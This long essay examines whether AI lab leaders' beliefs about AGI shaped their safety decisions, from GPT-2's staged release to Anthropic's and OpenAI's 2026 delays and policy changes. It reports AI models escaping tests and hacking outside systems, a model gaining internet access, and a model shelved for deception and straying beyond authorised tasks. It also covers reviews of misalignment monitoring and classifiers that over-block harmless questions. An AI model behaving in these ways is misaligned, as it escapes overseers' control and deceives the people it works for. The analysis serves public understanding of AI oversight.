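On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could write several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the full model and released one about 8% of its size. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk.

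When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, it quoted its Charter's forecast that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and said this might be the start of that. It called the decision an experiment and admitted "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could build a similar model, but hoped to gain some time and to get researchers debating what they should publish before models became more capable.

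In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing a model with 355 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns, followed by one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied the risks. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers thought GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Software for spotting machine-written text was right about 90 to 95% of the time. If one article in a hundred is fake, a detector with 95% accuracy still flags about five genuine articles for every fake one. With the last release, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

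Many AI researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. An open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, urged the company to publish it, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the fast.ai site, made a case for release without claiming to know the right answer. Others suspected a publicity stunt, and the announcement did bring headlines and end with an invitation to apply for jobs. But OpenAI then spent nine months collecting evidence and published findings that undercut its own warning, which makes a stunt less likely.

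OpenAI and its former policy lead, Miles Brundage, disagree about whether the company's beliefs about AGI explain its caution in releasing GPT-2. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which it could prepare for only by practising on weak systems. It says it therefore treated such systems, including GPT-2, with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Brundage, who was closely involved in the release, said publicly that "none of it" had rested on that view of AGI. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, he feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep shipping unless people who worry had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

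The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI gave fraud and propaganda as its reasons for holding back the full GPT-2 model and did not mention AGI. Releasing a model in steps and learning from each one is also very close to the "iterative deployment" that OpenAI now presents as the opposite approach. But the company tied the decision to its Charter, and a lab that expected language models to stay at GPT-2's level would have had little reason to practise for later ones. OpenAI may have wanted the practice because it believed general intelligence was near, and may have chosen GPT-2 for it because it feared misuse of that model.

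In 2024, Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, compared the episode to investing, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024). By then, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

### Two statements from 2023

OpenAI already had a very popular product when it published "Planning for AGI and Beyond" in February 2023. It noted that some people in the field considered the risks of AGI fictitious, but said it would "operate as if these risks are existential". It favoured independent audits before new releases and thought governments should have insight into the largest training runs. It also thought the most advanced labs might at some point need to limit how fast their compute grew, but did not say what would make this necessary. It gave no date for AGI.

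OpenAI's main argument was that releasing weaker systems early would let society adapt gradually, rather than having just "one shot to get it right". On this view, selling the product is itself a safety measure. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, weighs this argument against the worry that every advance shortens the time left before AGI. OpenAI answers that safety researchers learn faster when they have real systems to study. The dispute is partly about how much faster. If early releases cut the wait for AGI from ten years to six, safety research would have to go two-thirds faster to reach the same point.

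OpenAI also listed safeguards in its own structure, including nonprofit control, the cap on investors' returns and the promise to stop competing. By 2026 it had removed the cap, and its new principles did not repeat the promise.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence calls for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such fears and to show worried experts how many others shared them. The *Statement* left out when or how the danger might arise and what anyone should do about it, which helped people who disagreed on those questions to sign it.

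Chief executives rarely compare their own product to nuclear war, so the signatures are striking. But signing committed no one to anything, and a founder could have signed out of fear, to look responsible, or to advertise how powerful the technology was.

### Barkett's study of two essays

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both men were writing for general readers, within weeks of each other, as heads of competing companies with different attitudes to risk. Altman wrote about a thousand words in the manner of a prophet. Amodei's essay was about ten times as long and full of estimates and qualifications. Through close reading, Barkett found four rhetorical moves in both:

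- *Self-exemption.* The writer distances himself from hype and then engages in it. Amodei objects to AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to predict doubled lifespans and the end of most cancers.
- *Teleological naturalization.* The writer makes AGI seem like the next stage of history instead of the result of decisions by companies and investors. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages before the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked".
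- *Qualified acknowledgment.* The writer admits a problem and moves quickly past it. Altman accepts that AI will change jobs but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".
- *Implicit indispensability.* The writer makes his company seem necessary without promoting it openly. Neither man mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and each uses a "we" that can mean humanity or the company.

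Barkett concludes that the men write this way more because of their position in the industry than because of their personalities. He also thinks such essays help create a company's authority to speak for humanity's future, in addition to serving its existing interests.

Two essays are a small basis for a claim about an industry, and Barkett acknowledges that he has no evidence of how readers responded. He argues that competitors have reason to sound different, so their similarity must have a deeper cause. But Amodei worked at Altman's company until 2020, and the two may have picked up the same way of talking there. The study also has no comparison group. Heads of drug or rocket companies may make the same four moves, in which case belief in AGI would have little to do with them.

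Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* about benefits because he had until then concentrated on risks. He returned to risks in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026) recommended that essay more for its remedies than its warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Quartz thought even this essay could be read as "a positioning statement" for the head of a leading lab.

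### Deep hype and the TESCREAL critique

Most technology hype is short-lived, because customers soon find out whether the product works. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" for promises so large and so far off that nobody can check them yet. People disagree about what AGI is, when it will come and what it will be used for. He thinks this vagueness helps the companies, because each investor can imagine a different success and the companies can revise the promise after a disappointment.

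He connects this to venture capital, which funds unprofitable companies in the hope of exponential growth. Warnings of catastrophe also suit this kind of investing, because an investor can present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty when the company says it is protecting humanity's future.

This is a theoretical paper based on selected statements, and it is hard to imagine what a founder could say about AGI that would not count as deep hype. Its claim about checking predictions is also weaker for some founders than for others. Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 and Shane Legg's even odds by 2028 will be tested soon, though people may disagree about definitions. A promise that attracts money because it is vague can also turn out largely right, and part of this one has already come true. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observed in June 2026 that AI could hardly write code four years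 earlier and now wrote most of it at the leading companies.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ideals behind AGI to twentieth-century eugenics through seven overlapping movements. They use the acronym TESCREAL for these movements, which include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should be a central moral concern. They argue that people who want to build AGI and people who fear it often share the same picture of utopia or ruin, and that companies talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for the harm they do now.

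Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against its intended use, and because AGI has no defined use, Gebru and Torres think nobody can test it properly for safety. They want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead. The labs can reply that they test general models for specific dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. But these tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, so they leave much of the objection unanswered.

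### The case that warnings pay

The critics' strongest argument is that founders can benefit from warning about AI's dangers even if they believe the warnings. A founder who says his product might end the world is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. He draws attention away from present harms, which he could be sued for, and towards future ones. He seems responsible, so officials ask him to help write the rules, and a large company can afford to follow rules that would ruin a small one. Even a sincere founder may repeat the beliefs that benefit his company more often than the ones that don't.

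Karen Hao told Big Think that Musk and Altman were unhappy that Google dominated AI, wanted to dominate it themselves, and had a very good story about why this was right. The founders' emails support her claim that they were unhappy about Google's dominance, since Altman's opening argument to Musk was that someone other than Google should get to AGI first. The emails support the rest of her account less well, because the founders also worried about dictatorship and about everyone dying in private, where they had only one another to impress.

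Some of the warnings came before the founders had anything to sell. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, three months before he proposed the lab that became OpenAI to Musk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that the founders did not invent the danger to promote their companies. It is weaker evidence of why they kept talking about it once the warnings had become useful to them.

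Defenders also ask why a company interested only in sales would invite the government to regulate it. The answer depends on what regulation the company proposes. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed compulsory independent testing and giving the government legal power to block or delay dangerous releases. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block anything. Anthropic was therefore offering to risk much more than OpenAI.

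Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds would exempt small start-ups, which weakens the usual complaint that big companies support regulation to hold back smaller competitors. But the rules would still apply to a challenger at about the time it became a serious rival.

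### Proposals to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. SiliconANGLE headlined its article *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), but the company had written that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026).

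The employees' letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", also asked for the option to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes it as a request for the ability to brake, from people who disagree about much else. The signatories expected AI to take over AI research and feared that capabilities would then advance faster than humans could control them. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated research. According to the letter's text in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, they wanted this because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

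Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a well-known puzzle in game theory. The labs might all prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked two companies that month, Altman had said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

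Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Yet nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) were anonymous on the first-day list copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues checked the letter's claims from outside the labs. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less clear evidence that such automation would greatly accelerate AI progress. If they are right, the signatories had good reason to prepare a way to slow AI development, but less reason to expect to need it immediately.

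In early September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws told the labs to agree immediately on a way to pace themselves, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed about a week later, and Altman and Musk welcomed it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to hearing this from the head of Anthropic, which was winning that race, preparing to sell shares, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but argued that the industry should not be allowed to police itself.

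Amodei's November sequel partly answers that complaint because it was about legislation. He asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

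Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep competitors out. The charge is hard to settle for the waiting period, which would slow AI down, as Amodei wants, but also protect whoever was in front when it began. If the leading lab finishes a model four months before its nearest rival and each then waits 90 days, the leader is still four months ahead. Government power to block training is much harder to explain as self-protection, since officials could use it against Anthropic first.

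Altman and Brockman made a rival proposal on 30 November. The Next Web reported that they wanted the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words. In 2019, GPT-2 scored 8.6 on one such test, and OpenAI estimated that people score between 1 and 2 on it.

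Jared Kaplan answered for Anthropic four days later. He published the company's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that labs would respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour and can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. Kaplan had helped to discover that this kind of score falls predictably as compute grows, so his doubts carry some weight. The two companies had so far agreed mainly that they needed a measure, and agreeing on one would be progress.

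### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its share prospectus in October, between Amodei's two essays. American law makes a company liable for a material misstatement or omission in a prospectus even if it did not intend to mislead, and the usual legal protection for forecasts does not cover a first public offering. This makes the filing more reliable than an essay in some respects. But lawyers list risks liberally, because investors may sue over a danger the company left out and seldom over one it mentioned. The filing's reference to "existential risks to humanity" is therefore weaker evidence of belief than the same phrase in a private email would be.

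In Mowshowitz's reading, the plans Anthropic described to investors depend on AI helping to improve AI. A month later, Amodei asked Congress to delay that process by two or three months at each large step. An investor who took both documents seriously would have to assume that the delay would apply equally to Anthropic's rivals, or that Congress would never impose it.

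## Decisions in which safety had a cost

Anthropic has also held models back without waiting for Congress, and in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its own work on new models. A company that makes such decisions loses sales or falls behind competitors, so they are better evidence of sincerity than an essay or a signed statement. But a company can describe an ordinary delay as a sacrifice, so it matters who made the decision, what they gave up and what happened next.

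### Anthropic's first chatbot

By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had trained a chatbot its staff named Claude. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* describes a start-up of roughly 50 people in awe of what they had made. Dario Amodei knew that releasing Claude could bring the company fame and fortune, but he feared the consequences and kept it in-house. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

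Amodei said in early 2026 that launching Claude in 2022 might have pressed other companies to release their own models without proper safety checks, NDTV reported. He called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic had given a similar account in March 2023, before it became rich, when it wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research first and had released it once the public state of the art had nearly caught up.

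It is hard to estimate how much Anthropic lost by not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Claude might have become the best-known AI product in the world, as ChatGPT did, or it might have attracted little attention, since few people had heard of Anthropic. The delay probably had little benefit, because ChatGPT started the race a few months later anyway. Some people in the AI safety community suspect that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude and hurried to release ChatGPT because of it, though nobody has shown this.

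Some early backers got the impression that Anthropic had a general policy of never releasing a model better than the best one already available. Employees have since disputed that it promised this. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat its rivals on most common benchmarks. The 2022 decision is a poor guide to what Anthropic would do later, because a company of 50 people with no customers can skip a launch much more easily than one that has to pay for ever larger training runs.

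### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It said it had spent more than six months making the model safer, and it gave over 50 outside experts early access to look for dangerous behaviour. It also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the AI race. The forecasters thought waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

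In the months before it released GPT-4, OpenAI had a model far better than anything on the market and earned little from it. But some of the work done in that time, such as training GPT-4 to follow instructions, also made it a better product. While it was being careful with GPT-4, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used an older, weaker model and started a race among AI companies.

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the safety board's approval. Keach Hagey, a biographer of Sam Altman, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learnt of this from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway. By her account, Altman also told the directors that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. When Helen Toner, one of the directors,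 asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about another dispute in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, and she said no. Murati now runs a competing company, but Hagey had reported the episode a year before the trial.

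Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy and did not think he had misled the people he did business with. He may have misunderstood the lawyers. According to Hagey, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of one the company already sold, and a reasonable person could think it needed less scrutiny. Still, reviewing an updated model is presumably a much smaller burden than a six-month delay. If Murati is right, Altman tried to avoid such a review after OpenAI had accepted the delay for GPT-4.

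### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever. The board's stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and its announcement did not mention safety.

The sworn testimony from 2026 is mostly about candour too. When asked whether Altman had been honest with her by the autumn of 2023, Murati answered "Not always", and she agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that several witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, described concerns about his truthfulness. According to KTVU, Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board. He described "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference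 of opinion, and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

Some of Altman's statements that the directors doubted were about safety reviews. Toner, one of the directors, had also co-written a paper that October which praised Anthropic for delaying Claude and contrasted this with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. The paper treated the delay as a "costly signal", an act that is believable because whoever takes it gives something up. Altman complained that the paper had harmed OpenAI, and Toner has said that he then tried to push her off the board.

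There is good evidence that OpenAI's board did not remove Altman to stop him from rushing out a dangerous AI, although that is the popular story. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for the last days of the crisis, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI commissioned the review and published only a summary, but the main finding agrees with what the directors announced.

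The dismissal was therefore mainly about candour, which mattered for safety because directors can't use their power to stop a release if they can't rely on what they're told about safety reviews. Altman was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Employees had money as well as loyalty at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board. The episode showed later directors the risk of challenging a chief executive, but it doesn't show much about timelines, because people on both sides thought AGI might be near.

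### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework from a major lab two months before that crisis, and OpenAI and DeepMind followed. Companies write these rules before anyone has a finished model and a launch date to protect. People who expected slow progress could wait until the danger appeared before writing them.

Anthropic's first policy reflected an expectation of rapid progress. It required the company to test its models every three months, or sooner if "effective compute" had grown fourfold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with gains in how efficiently the software uses it. The tests were meant to give warning while a dangerous model would still require about six times as much effective compute as the model being tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, gives an example in which effective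 compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin would last just under ten months. If AI doubled the pace of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the margin would last less than five months.

Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons shows how a threshold leads to a safeguard:

1. *The threshold.* Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
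2. *The test.* Staff and outside experts measure how much the model helps. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the line, so it acted as if it had.
3. *The safeguards.* Separate AI models, called classifiers, check what users ask and what Claude writes, and block dangerous answers. Approved users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways round the classifiers, and protects the model's weights, the learnt numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.
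4. *The argument.* A developer should be able to argue strongly that these measures keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it.

Using classifiers has a commercial cost because they also block some harmless questions. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has said biologists joke about how strict Claude is and rivals sometimes use this in their sales pitches. He also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

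On a page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. This is more serious because weak testing makes a model seem safer than it is. Anthropic judged the risk from all these lapses to be minimal.

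### What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic also wrote of its first policy that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards weren't ready, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the main thing it removed was the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this rewrite the most significant update the policy has had.

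| | First version, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | pause training of more powerful models | free to pause, but required to delay only in two situations |
| What Anthropic promises | to keep the risk from its own models acceptable | to carry out its own plans and promote stricter rules for the whole industry |
| Role of competitors | none | decides whether a delay is compulsory |
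| Regular checks | tests every three months, or after fourfold growth in effective compute | a public risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic must now delay in two situations, both involving AI able to automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

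This does not cover the case people worry about most, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. OpenAI's promise to stop competing does not cover that case either. Amodei has written that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic defends easing its safety restrictions by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

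Many critics think Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now consider the labs' safety commitments worthless. In a reply quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had himself tied up so that he could not give in to the Sirens. The comparison is a good one, because the policy was supposed to hold under pressure and Anthropic released itself from it when competition became intense.

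Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks less was lost when Anthropic amended its safety policy. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she complains that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing systems, including from ordinary chatbot errors.

In the policy, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, having to pause while reckless rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen". Changing a rule openly before an emergency is more honest than breaking it during one, but the company gave up the promise before finding out whether keeping it would do the harm it predicted.

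The new policy does add some checks. One concerns "marginal risk", the danger that a company's model adds to what other companies' models already create. Suppose four companies each sell a model that could help a terrorist build a weapon. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist can use another, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing, even though the four models together create the whole danger. Whenever Anthropic relies heavily on this argument, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The trust can also demand an outside review.

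Amodei now wants the government to block the training and release of new models until safeguards exist, which is close to what Anthropic once promised to do alone. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting compute because it would give companies an incentive to build safer technology. Anthropic's original policy gave it that incentive whatever its competitors did.

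### Anthropic's delays in 2026

Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. By Amodei's account, that was also the month it first had its Mythos-class models, which are very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Until June it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence while it built stronger safeguards. Constantin reports that Amodei thinks this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting such flaws.

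Amodei expected extremely capable AI within a year or two and still kept a finished model off the general market, which is close to what the caution reading predicts. Anthropic's written policy was also a poor guide to its conduct, since the company no longer promised to pause but still accepted a delay of about four months.

In a further delay, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if necessary. If a company's typical lead over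 competitors is three months, a six-week delay takes up nearly half of it.

Anthropic had also postponed some launches until its misuse classifiers improved, and had restricted its own employees' use of one new model during further testing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Losing that many AI engineers from product work would be expensive for most companies, and the transfer could last much longer than the delay.

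Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. Some investors may have liked the caution, but the rise is hard to interpret because rumours had also spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company has not confirmed the rumours. If restraint does raise the share price, it is weaker evidence of sincerity, but much easier to sustain.

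Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on how to make later models more capable. This is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants Congress to require. The trial would set the company back only slightly, but it may show whether people find anything useful during the wait.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning earlier in the year, for more urgent reasons. Its models had escaped from tests and hacked outside systems that summer, and Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had escaped too. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

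OpenAI went further when it stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to keep looking for ways a model could get out, and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also reviews each model before staff may use it and again before the public can.

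These pauses show that OpenAI was willing to leave very expensive computers partly idle. They are weaker evidence of foresight, because the company paused after something had gone wrong. A company with no view on AGI would probably also stop if its software broke into other people's systems, if only for legal reasons.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more telling. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Saachi Jain, then in charge of safety, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost about a month of sales and whatever it had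 spent on the abandoned version.

OpenAI gave up a planned launch after its safety staff found a problem, even though competitors were selling their own models. This suggests that safety tests still influenced its decisions despite the summer's departures and reorganisations. But OpenAI could also have had a commercial reason, since few businesses want to buy an assistant that deceives them. Withholding a model that customers wanted because safety staff distrusted it would be stronger evidence that safety tests mattered.

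### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claims

Delaying a model makes sense only if people can tell when it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It argued that the models were probably not very capable of acting in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained.

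Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), evaluators at METR, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

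This result is uncomfortable for a company that expects rapid progress, since any argument that a model is safe because it can't do much damage gets weaker with each new model. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that the case for safety may rest on limited abilities at first but will need other evidence later. If Amodei's forecast is right, the company has little time to find that evidence.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. METR had much better access for two further studies in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

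Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a sensible precaution for people who fear a race, but it also prevents the public from checking how fast AI development is moving.

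### Restraint, haste and the releases nobody sees

Most of the people who made these decisions expected AGI within years or a few decades. They sometimes chose restraint and sometimes haste, so that expectation alone does not predict either choice. Dario Amodei withheld Claude in 2022, led Anthropic when it dropped, in February 2026, its promise to pause, and kept Mythos from the general public that spring.

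As the expected date of AGI got closer, the labs weakened their permanent promises and accepted temporary delays more often. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, and two months later OpenAI omitted the promise to stop competing from its new principles. Between February and November, the two companies also held back or postponed several models. Someone who thinks AGI is two years away, rather than 20, has more reason to want six weeks of extra safety work, but also more reason to fear an open-ended promise that could put the company out of the race.

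The delays were also easier to accept because staff could usually name a specific problem, such as a model's skill at hacking or tendency to deceive, and a condition for resuming work. None of these companies has given up its place at the frontier for the sake of safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what would convince him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, which fits these cases better than an account of consistent caution or racing.

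The record is also incomplete, which could mislead in either direction. Launches are public, but a model that a company quietly drops may leave no public trace. Altman testified that if OpenAI decides for safety reasons not to sell some of its research, Microsoft can't sell it either. Outsiders might never hear of such a decision, so the labs may have been more careful than they seem.

They may also have been less careful. In October 2026, Amodei published a list of nine costly decisions in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He chose cases that reflected well on Anthropic and left out the occasions when someone proposed a delay and the company went ahead. Corner-cutting is also hard to detect. OpenAI's own directors learned of the test in India by chance, and Murati's account of the skipped review became sworn evidence only because Musk sued.

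Anthropic now gives staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could keep a dated record of every model that a company finished, delayed or abandoned, including the reasons people gave at the time and the proposed delays that the company rejected. They could then publish the totals a year or two later without revealing much that would help a rival.

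## Comparison with companies that did not expect AGI soon

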